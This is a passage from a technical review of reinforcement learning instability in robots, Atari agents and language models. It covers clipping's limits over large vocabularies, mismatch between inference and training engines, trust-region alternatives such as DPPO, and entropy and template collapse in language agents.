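Several differences could explain why these robots did not collapse as the Atari agents had. The over-trained runs took about 40,000 gradient steps, compared with roughly half a million or more in the experiments of Moalla and colleagues. Their training also adjusted the learning rate to keep policy changes near a target size, which limits those changes in addition to clipping. Each batch came from 4,096 simulated robots, compared with 8 parallel games on Atari. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that collecting data from more parallel games consistently raised the feature rank of PPO agents,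 probably because the data were more varied.

Tommaselli and colleagues also tested PFO in ordinary runs with 5 epochs. On flat ground, it raised the feature rank for all three robots, but its effect on reward ranged from a 5 per cent loss to a 3 per cent gain. These runs were not collapsing, so they provide little evidence about whether PFO prevents collapse. They suggest that raising the rank of a healthy agent brings little benefit.

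For robots, shrinking action noise is a rival explanation that does not involve features. A robot policy usually outputs an average action and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, which tends to shrink during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under mild assumptions, the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpness of the loss surface at least as fast as 1/σ². This happens because a small shift in the average changes the action probabilities more when there is less noise. For an action one standard deviation above the average, moving the average 0.1 towards it gives a probability ratio of 1.10 if σ is 1, and 1.65 if σ is 0.1.

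Grieco and colleagues tested this on the ant with changing floor friction. Penalising large weights, which was known to prevent collapse there, also kept σ from shrinking as far. When they left out the penalty but made σ follow the path it had taken with the penalty, the ant did equally well. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented collapse, but rewards stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. This also helps explain why adjusting Adam only delays the ant's collapse, because smaller steps are safer on a sharper surface but do not stop it from getting sharper.

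Shrinking noise cannot explain the Atari collapses, because those agents choose from a fixed list of actions and have no σ. Their policies also ended with high rather than low entropy. Shrinking noise remains a plausible explanation for some of the robot collapses that Moalla and colleagues observed. In their main robot experiments, σ was computed from the features, so both mechanisms may have contributed.

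### How far the result reaches

The evidence that poor features weaken the trust region comes mainly from the period around collapse, as Moalla and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that prevention should start early because the features deteriorate long before then, but a moderate fall in rank did not predict clipping failures in their data. Klein and colleagues still consider it an open question whether rank collapse causes plasticity loss or is a symptom of it.

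Dead units are not a reliable sign of aligned gradients either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the rank of the neural tangent kernel, a more direct measure of the proposed mechanism because it reflects how much updates on different states overlap. The share of dormant units in PPO agents rose in every setting with ReLUs, but the kernel's rank fell only in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. A version of PPO that repeatedly reset its dormant units had almost none, yet its kernel's rank fell in three settings.

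The networks Moalla and colleagues studied were also small, and none were transformers or used normalisation layers or weight decay. Adding normalisation could help or hurt. *Plasticine* (2025), a software library for plasticity research, describes layer normalisation as highly effective against plasticity loss. But *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) found that adding batch normalisation to PPO caused rewards to collapse. Batch normalisation uses different statistics during training than during data collection, so the policy being updated no longer matched the one that gathered the data. Transformers avoid this mismatch because they normalise each token position separately.

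Moalla and colleagues saw clipping break down at single-digit feature ranks and suggest that this threshold may be related to the small number of actions in Atari games. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and has thousands of features, so if it has such a threshold, it could be at a very different rank. Clipping can also fail in language models whose features are intact, partly because, as Qi and colleagues point out, it estimates the change in a whole distribution from a single sampled token.

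## Does clipping keep a language model close to its previous policy?

At each position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to each token in a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, and a single update can change every probability. Qi and colleagues argue that clipping is poorly suited to a vocabulary this large.

### One token's ratio and the whole distribution

A natural measure of how far an update has moved a distribution is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

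D = ½ Σ_a | π(a) − μ(a) | = ½ E_{a∼μ} | r(a) − 1 |

Here μ is the policy that generated the data, π is the updated policy and r(a) is the probability ratio π(a)/μ(a). In the second form, D is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Clipping checks |r − 1| for one such token, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of that average.

Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, so clipping removes the token's gradient, although its probability rose by less than 0.01. Another update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping does nothing, even though the probability changed by 0.19, about 19 times as much as in the first update.

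The second update also shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the lost probability goes to all the other tokens in proportion, so that their combined share rises from 0.01 to 0.20. In 99 cases out of 100, the model wrote the likely token and the ratio is 0.81. In the remaining case, it wrote another token and the ratio is 20. Clipping acts only in that case, even though the distribution has shifted by the same amount in all 100.

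Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the clipped tokens included many numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark a step in the reasoning. Removing the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the smaller model learn substantially faster.

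### What length does to the guarantee

The worst-case bound that Qi and colleagues derive for language models guarantees a minimum improvement:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

J is the expected reward, and L is the improvement that the unclipped objective predicts. ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, T is the maximum length in tokens, and D is now the largest shift at any position in any context. The last term is the possible error, which grows with the square of the length because a changed token alters the context for every later token, so each pair of positions contributes to the error.

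With rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, D must stay below about 0.00022 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.000022 for one of 10,000. Clipping permits a single shift of 0.19, which would raise the error bound for 1,000 tokens above 70,000, too high to be useful when no reward exceeds 1.

This is a worst case because it is calculated as if every position had shifted as much as the one that shifted most. A second bound replaces the error term with 4ξ times the expected sum of the shifts over a response. If each response of 1,000 tokens contains one position that shifts by 0.01 and nothing else changes, the possible error is 0.04 under the second bound and 200 under the first. Qi and colleagues describe the second bound as tighter for long responses, but when all positions shift equally, the first bound gives the smaller error as long as D is below 2/(T − 1), or about 0.002 for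 1,000 tokens.

### Data that are off-policy before the first update

Large RL systems usually run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both hold the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The data are therefore off-policy from the start, meaning they come from a different policy than the one being trained.

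*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the differences to two sources. The engines use different code for the same operations, and they may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some are not. In one response by Qwen3-8B, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest difference in log-probability within a batch could come close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

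The mismatch between training and inference engines is larger in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each of their expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, which affects all later layers. A weight update can also change the routing. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared an MoE model with a dense model, which has no experts. The differences between engines stayed close to zero for the dense model, but the MoE model had a long tail of large differences, which became heavier as the engines selected different experts in more layers.

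Yu and colleagues also show why these differences interact badly with ratios. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and k is that probability divided by the inference engine's, then

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where ε is the difference between the engines in log-odds. If e^ε is 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. The same numerical discrepancy therefore looks large on unlikely tokens and almost disappears on likely ones.

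Agent training often adds another source of off-policy data. To save time, systems collect trajectories while training continues, so some of the data come from older weights.

### Runs that collapse because of the mismatch alone

*Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether the mismatch can ruin a run by itself, using VeXact, an inference engine built so that its probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The first experiments used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574, but it began to decline after step 280 and fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact. Only the inference engine differed,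 so this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the decline.

Clipping did not solve the problem. Under GRPO, the dense Qwen3-1.7B held a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the researchers tried two ways of obtaining the old probabilities for the ratio:

- **Recomputing them in the training engine.** The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. Recomputation makes every ratio start at exactly 1, so clipping cannot respond to the mismatch.
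- **Taking them from the inference engine.** The reward fell to about 0.4. The ratio now includes the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, which may not improve what the inference engine writes. In a check on the first ten steps of another run, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, none did.

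VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model. With recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of KL divergence stayed flat for the first 700 steps even as the reward fell, so an engineer monitoring them would not have noticed the problem in time.

The mismatch can also grow during a run. *Beyond Precision* (2026) links this growth to gradient noise. Lowering the learning rate when the average response length surged kept the mismatch small and stabilised training.

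### Limiting the shift instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's structure but changes when a token's gradient is removed. DPPO removes the gradient if the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favors and the distribution has shifted by more than a threshold δ. Computing the full shift would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, |π(a) − μ(a)|. With δ = 0.15, the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 keeps its gradient, and the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 loses it. This version misses shifts among the other tokens, but a version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

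To test stability, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100 per cent accuracy, and DPPO did. Methods with no trust region collapsed, despite the very small learning rates that are usual for language models. A method that clipped relative to recomputed probabilities also collapsed, as did DPPO when the researchers made it use them.

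Very few updates caused the damage. Qi and colleagues started with an unstable method that placed no limits on updates, then blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total, stabilised training, but blocking only those with falls of at least 0.8 did not. They suggest that heavily penalising a high-probability token may corrupt the model's existing knowledge.

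In five larger set-ups, including ones with Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-8B-Base, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME problems than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. GRPO collapsed in one of these set-ups. Most of this evidence comes from single-turn mathematics, although DPPO also did better in a multi-turn Sudoku test with a small model.

DPPO does not satisfy the worst-case bound. The stability test allowed about 8,000 tokens. At that length, keeping the error below 0.1 would require shifts below 0.00003, but DPPO permitted shifts of 0.15. The bound helps explain why length matters, but it does not predict where training will fail. With DPPO, as with clipping, updates on other tokens can still push a probability past the limit.

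In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar rule by making the limits on the ratio depend on the token's old probability p. A fixed upper limit of 1.2 lets a token at 0.08 rise only to 0.096 but doesn't restrict the rise of a token at 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. In the total variation version of BandPO, the upper limit is 1 + δ/p, which gives the same cut-off as the simplest DPPO. The researchers tested a version based on KL divergence on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Average scores on three mathematics competitions were 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, which repeatedly collapsed around step 340 on the smallest model. Loosening BandPO's limits on likely tokens lowered the average score for all four models, which supports the view that large shifts in likely tokens do harm. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO ended with an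 entropy of 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, project each token distribution back into the trust region. If its KL divergence from the old distribution exceeds a limit, they replace it in the objective with a compromise:

π_projected ∝ ( π_old^η · π_new )^( 1/(η + 1) )

Becker and colleagues choose η so that the result just meets the limit. For the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80, η = 1 would bring it back to 0.95. Tokens outside the limit still contribute a gradient, and an extra penalty pulls the network's actual output towards the projection. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, success on held-out mathematics problems rose from 64.0 per cent with clipping to 69.1 per cent with projection. On programming tasks, Qwen3 models gained 7 to 18 points. Projection affected roughly as many tokens as clipping, so the improvement did not come simply from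 restraining more tokens. The tests covered only dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not cover expert routing.

Probability smoothing is a weaker alternative. In *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026) replace the ratio r with (1 − α)r + α and call the result a soft trust region. But the gradient of this expression is 1 − α times the unclipped gradient, so nothing prevents repeated updates from moving the policy arbitrarily far. Adam would also largely cancel that constant factor. On Qwen2-Math-1.5B, smoothing scored 79.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 70.3 for clipping. Making a single update per batch, which needs no clipping, scored 78.4. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model with the same training data, the single-update method did best, although it collapsed in one exploratory run on a 7-billion-parameter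 model. Responses had at most 128 tokens, so these experiments provide little evidence about long trajectories.

### Correcting the mismatch

Another approach is to multiply each token's gradient by the ratio k, which corrects for the difference between the engines. This correction is unbiased for each token in its context, but a few very large ratios can dominate the update, so most methods cap or discard them. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which caps k at 1 + λ(1 − p). With their λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99.

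They trained three MoE models on GSM8K with three seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Discard extreme ratios (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
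| Sequence-level ratio (GSPO) | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 number format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS did best on all three models, but the gaps on the two right-hand models are small. The uncorrected runs also improved on the starting models, so a mismatch does not always lead to collapse.

GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole response, has had mixed results. It came second on Qwen3-30B-A3B but brought no gain on the Qwen1.5 model. When Becker and colleagues used it with clipping on the dense Qwen3-8B, training diverged and success fell to zero. When they replaced clipping with their projection, GSPO reached 70.6 per cent on held-out problems.

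The results on capping also conflict. Qi and colleagues found that capping the ratios made unstable methods collapse sooner, probably because the cap reduces the weight of unlikely tokens. In the VeXact experiments, however, combining a cap with discarding whole responses with a large total mismatch gave results close to the exact engine's. Yu and colleagues partly explain the conflict by showing that it matters which tokens lose weight. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS but reduced average accuracy on the Qwen1.5 model to 8.9 per cent.

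Routing replay addresses one source of the mismatch in MoE models by recording which experts the inference engine used and making the training engine use the same ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qi and colleagues found that DPPO without replay outperformed the other methods with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

### Instability without feature collapse

In the VeXact experiments, replacing the inference engine was enough to prevent collapse with the same model, data and learning algorithm, so feature damage from long training had not made collapse inevitable. DPPO also stabilised training without directly changing the features. A falling reward or a spike in the gradients is therefore not in itself evidence of feature collapse in a language model. Engineers can check for the numerical cause by comparing the two engines' probabilities for the same tokens, but they need to measure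 the features to detect feature collapse.

The two problems could still occur together. Bad updates might damage the features, and damaged features might be one reason the mismatch grows during a run. These experiments tracked quantities such as reward, entropy and the mismatch itself, which are not enough to determine whether either effect occurs.

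## How do the features and behaviour of language agents degrade during RL?

RL can degrade a language model's behaviour in several ways, and a few studies have traced this to the model's features or gradients. The best-known failure is entropy collapse, in which the model's responses become nearly identical. This is typical of single-turn reasoning.

### Entropy collapse and negative interference

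A formula that Li and colleagues derive in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows when entropy falls:

dH/dt = − Cov( log π(y), d/dt log π(y) )

H is the entropy of the policy's responses y to one prompt, and Cov is the covariance over responses drawn from the policy. When already likely responses gain probability, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the only two possible responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. It falls to 0.06 if training raises the first probability to 0.99, and rises to 0.67 if training lowers it to 0.6.

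RL usually pushes in the first direction because a model learns only from the responses it produces. A correct solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled will rarely appear in a group of eight attempts, while a common one earns a reward in almost every group.

Collapse can be very fast on tasks that are far too hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, or about half an hour. Almost no attempt could succeed, so groups of attempts received only zero rewards, and the model ended up producing a four-token output. The training job kept running and the loss kept changing, so the run looked normal from outside.

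Training on one problem can also damage performance on another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. A small update on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of response y′ to problem x′ by about

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · ⟨ ∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y′|x′) ⟩

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and the angle brackets denote a dot product between two gradients. This is the same kind of overlap that lets an update on one Atari screen change a PPO agent's policy on another.

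Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tracked how each update changed the probabilities of four stored responses per problem, which they had sampled from the base model. As training went on, these changes grew larger and the correct stored responses became less likely. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

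GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, but lowered its Pass@256 from 66.9 to 60.7. Part of the reason is that Qwen's mathematics models can reason in either code or ordinary language, and training shifted them towards ordinary language on all problems. That style was more accurate than code on the training problems but less accurate on Minerva.

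Clipping did little to stop the interference. The average of the probability ratios outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch, but the violations grew steadily on the stored responses. This resembles what happened in the PPO agents, although Nguyen and colleagues measured only output probabilities. They interpret the growing changes as a sign that the model is getting worse at telling problems apart, but a simpler effect also contributes. When a token's probability is 0.1, a small rise in its score changes its log-probability nine times as much as the same rise would at a probability of 0.9. The stored responses were becoming unlikely, so their log-probabilities would have grown more sensitive to such changes even if the features had stayed the same.

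Their remedy, SELF, skips problems that the model's most likely response already solves and adds a penalty for losing the base model's responses. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 30.4 per cent on single attempts and 71.7 on Pass@256. The narrowing is therefore avoidable, and it may also be less of a problem when models use tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that average accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts rose together, by more than 10 per cent on two mathematics competitions. The paper suggests that tool outputs keep adding new information to training.

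### Why entropy surges in agents

The agents that Li and colleagues trained went through a different cycle, in which entropy fell, surged and subsided again. The agents were Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO or GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents. Their tasks were household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping on the simulated site WebShop, and questions that require a search engine. The surges occurred even though all runs included a small KL penalty, which weakly tied the agents to a reference policy.

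The initial fall comes from learning the format. An attempt succeeds only if its tool calls are well formed and its result is right, so

P(success) = P(valid format) · P(right result | valid format)

Early training mostly teaches the format because this initially raises the success rate more than improving accuracy does. If 10 per cent of attempts are well formed and half of those are right, the success rate is 5 per cent. Making another 10 per cent of attempts well formed, with the same accuracy, raises it to 10 per cent, while improving the accuracy of the well-formed attempts from 50 to 60 per cent raises it to only 6 per cent. As the agent learns the format, probability moves from many malformed trajectories to fewer valid ones. Llama models that had already been trained on examples of agent behaviour before RL almost skipped this phase.

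The valid trajectories have similar features inside the network. Li and colleagues averaged the last-layer features of Qwen2.5-7B over each trajectory and plotted the averages. Correct and wrong trajectories overlapped heavily on all three tasks, and agent trajectories clustered much more tightly than responses to ordinary chat prompts. Averaging over hundreds of tokens may hide differences at the few tokens that decide whether an attempt succeeds. Similarity between trajectories also doesn't establish a low feature rank, which the paper does not report.

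Three lemmas connect this similarity to rising entropy. The first splits the dot product between the gradients of two trajectories i and j into two parts:

⟨g_i, g_j⟩ = Σ_k Σ_k′ α_(ik,jk′) · ⟨h_ik, h_jk′⟩ + (a term from the earlier layers)

Here h_ik is the feature vector at token k of trajectory i. The factor α compares the two prediction errors, each being the one-hot vector of the token written minus the predicted probabilities. An update on one trajectory affects the other more strongly when their features are more similar.

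The direction of the effect depends on α. Suppose the model gives two tokens equal probability. If both trajectories contain the same one, α is 0.5, and penalising the wrong trajectory also makes the right one less likely. If they contain different tokens, α is −0.5, and penalising the wrong trajectory makes the right one more likely. Tokens the model predicted with near certainty contribute little, because their prediction errors are close to zero. Similar features are therefore harmful only if the same-token cases outweigh the different-token cases.

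The second lemma describes what happens to a whole group of G attempts. If c_j is the average dot product between the gradient of attempt j and those of all attempts in the group, the average log-likelihood changes at the rate

(1/G) Σ_i d/dt log π(y_i) = η Σ_j A_j c_j

In the lamp example, the two successes each have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures −0.25, so the terms cancel if c_j is the same for all eight attempts. If c_j is 2 for the successes and 4 for the failures, the sum is 3 − 6 = −3, and the attempts become less likely on average. Under the stronger assumptions that all the gradients point in similar directions and those of the failures are clearly larger, even the correct attempts are certain to become less likely.

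Li and colleagues checked this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model just before and just after a surge on WebShop. Before the surge, failed attempts had larger values of c_j than successful ones. Afterwards, the difference had shrunk and partly reversed. They also found that the likelihood of correct and valid trajectories fell during training. It declined gently in ALFWorld, but in the search task it dropped sharply late in training and then partly recovered.

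The third lemma is the entropy formula given earlier. Once the format is learned, valid trajectories are the likely ones. If their probability falls, the covariance turns negative and entropy rises. The model then samples a wider range of trajectories, whose features are less alike, so failures do less damage to successes. Training can then reinforce the successes again, entropy falls, and the trajectories become similar enough for another surge.

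The before-and-after comparison fits this account, but it covers only one event, and a surge changes much more than the dot products. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, concluded that there was little interference between correct and wrong attempts at mathematics problems. At the start of training, the gradients of correct and wrong attempts at a hard problem were very similar. These gradients later opposed each other on problems the model went on to learn, but stayed aligned on those it never learned.

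The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues count only opposing gradients as interference, which makes sense if the gradients already include the sign of the advantage. The lemmas use plain log-likelihood gradients, which are harmful when they align. Whether the result contradicts the lemmas depends on which kind of gradient the comparison used.

### What the surges leave behind

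To see how behaviour changed, Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 trajectories from each of several checkpoints. During surges, the agents more often repeated whole sentences and selected product attributes that did not appear on the web page. Formatting errors also increased.

Some of these habits outlasted the surge in entropy. An attempt that repeats itself can still end with the right purchase, and RL then rewards the repetition along with everything else. Repetition could therefore become more common even as entropy returned to normal. In the worst case, the reward for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop fell to zero after a surge and never recovered.

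Li and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, adds a small classifier that predicts from the features at each token whether the trajectory will be correct. Training the classifier and the model together pushes the features of correct and wrong trajectories apart. The classifier is not needed after training. The table gives success rates on WebShop in per cent.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO + SEAL | GiGPO | GiGPO + SEAL |
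|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.00 | 79.69 | 75.00 | 78.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.04 | 81.25 | 71.88 | 80.47 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.28 | 77.73 | 71.88 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.95 | 80.08 | 75.00 | 79.69 |

The rise from 0 to 79.69 per cent compares SEAL with a run that had collapsed. The same model reached 75 per cent with GiGPO alone, so it was well able to do the task. The paper gives averages over three runs for the two larger models with GRPO, and these are a better guide to the typical benefit. SEAL raised the average success rate of Llama3.2-3B from 67.1 to 77.0 per cent, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 77.0 to 77.7, which is within the variation between runs.

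SEAL also made the entropy curves smoother and reduced repetition, as one would expect if overlapping features cause the surges. But the classifier also gives the network a training signal at every token, even in groups where all attempts fail and RL provides none. In the Atari experiments, learning to predict frequent rewards also helped keep shared features from collapsing. Some of SEAL's benefit may come from this extra signal, whether or not it reduces interference between trajectories.

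### Template collapse

Entropy can also appear normal while an agent's reasoning becomes useless. *RAGEN* (2025) reported an early version of this problem, called the "Echo Trap". Agents playing small games began with varied reasoning but ended up repeating fixed phrases. Entropy and the spread of rewards often became unstable before the average reward fell. The size of the gradient spiked later, at step 170 in a gambling task, 110 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 90 in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. Agents were unlikely to recover after such a spike.

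In that study, the agents' reasoning had become repetitive, which an entropy curve can show. The follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes template collapse, a failure that an entropy curve does not detect. The agent still varies its reasoning from one attempt to the next, but the reasoning no longer depends on the task it is given. In Sokoban, for example, an agent might write about planning carefully and avoiding dead ends in many different wordings without mentioning where the boxes are.

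The distinction follows from a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything the agent has read and written so far, and Z is the reasoning it writes next. Entropy monitors usually track H(Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

If an agent sees four equally common inputs X and has eight equally likely lines of reasoning Z for each, with no overlap between inputs, then H(Z | X) is ln 8 = 2.08 and I(X; Z) is ln 4 = 1.39. If it instead uses the same eight lines for all four inputs, I(X; Z) is 0 but H(Z | X) is still 2.08, so a monitor that tracks H(Z | X) would show no change.

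True mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues use a retrieval test. They take a piece of reasoning and compute its probability under the model for every prompt in the batch. The test counts as passed if the prompt that actually produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the prompt would pass 1 time in 64, or 1.56 per cent. A continuous version compares log-probabilities per token:

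Î = average of (1/|Z|) · [ log p(Z | X_own) − log( (1/P) Σ_j p(Z | X_j) ) ]

where |Z| is the number of reasoning tokens and P is the number of prompts. Both versions reuse trajectories from training and need no second model. They can detect reasoning that ignores the prompt, but a high score does not establish that the reasoning is good. An agent that merely copied out the prompt would pass easily.

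The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 iterations on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. In runs that went wrong, the mutual information measure fell well before the success rate, while entropy stayed high. Checking the format could not replace measuring mutual information, since some runs had low mutual information even though their outputs were almost perfectly formed.

Across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and amounts of filtering, the best mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. The 0.39 correlation is modest, and it may overstate how well the measure would predict failure in an ordinary run, because some of these runs used filtering, which tends to raise both mutual information and success.

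### Weak rewards and filtering

Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. They show that the part of the gradient that comes from rewards has an upper limit:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C · √Var(R | x)

Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for attempts at prompt x, and C is a constant. When the variance is zero, only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus contribute to the gradient. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from these regularisers stayed flat. On prompts with little variance, the regularisers can dominate and make the model treat different inputs more alike.

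This bound applies to advantages that are not divided by the group's standard deviation. The original GRPO does divide by it, so even tiny differences in reward produce full-sized advantages. If those differences are due to chance, the update is large and mostly noise. The measurements suggest this also happens, since prompts with almost no reward variance still produced substantial task gradients.

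To test the explanation, the researchers divided Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Success rates were 21.1 and 19.5 per cent for the two quarters with the most variance, and 10.7 and 11.0 per cent for the other two. The mutual information measure fell from 0.95 in the top quarter to 0.73 in the bottom one. This is good evidence that models learn more from prompts with varied rewards, but weaker evidence about the regularisers, because a model that receives almost no reward signal would learn little even without them.

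The remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones that together account for a set share of the total reward variance, such as 90 per cent. This extends the common practice of discarding groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. With PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, filtering raised the best success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6 to 74.5 per cent. It also shortened each training step by 26 to 41 per cent in a test on Sokoban, because fewer trajectories were used to compute the gradient.

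Filtering works less well when reward variance poorly reflects how much the agent can learn from a prompt. In FrozenLake, where the ice makes some moves random, the advantage of filtering disappeared once the randomness reached 80 per cent. In one GRPO set-up on the same game, all prompts had similar reward variance, so filtering discarded useful data and success fell by 5 points.

In another comparison on Sokoban, mutual information and performance did not always rise together. Training on only the best and worst attempts at every prompt raised the success rate from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent but lowered mutual information from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering whole prompts instead raised both, to 23.6 per cent and 1.80. An agent can therefore improve while its reasoning becomes less specific to the task, at least for a while.

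### Broken tool calls and intact skills

Some collapses that look like a complete loss of ability affect only one output format. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate on the held-out tasks fell from 3.5 per cent to zero.

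The failure involved control tokens, which mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. At first, the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart, but then fragments of tool-call markup began to appear in its replies. By the end, it mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn.

The researchers then tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, a different set of tool-use tasks, in two formats. In the format used for training, it scored 0, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75, compared with 26.00. Most of the model's tool-use ability had therefore survived, but a shift in the probabilities of a few tokens prevented the model from using it in the training format.

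This evidence covers only simple tool use. In ACEBench's own format, both models scored zero on the multi-turn tasks, so the comparison cannot show whether RL damaged the skills it was meant to improve. The study also measured only outputs, and a model can keep an old skill even if its features have changed.

Supervised examples prevented the collapse in some cases. When Hao and colleagues alternated RL with SFT on correct solutions to tasks that the model had failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 20.0 per cent and Qwen3-1.7B reached 23.25 per cent. Adding written reflections on the model's own attempts raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 25.75 per cent. Doing all the SFT before RL helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to zero. SFT also made the models dependent on the training format. After SFT alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.1 on ACEBench in that format and 0 in the other, whereas GRPO had produced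 the reverse pattern.

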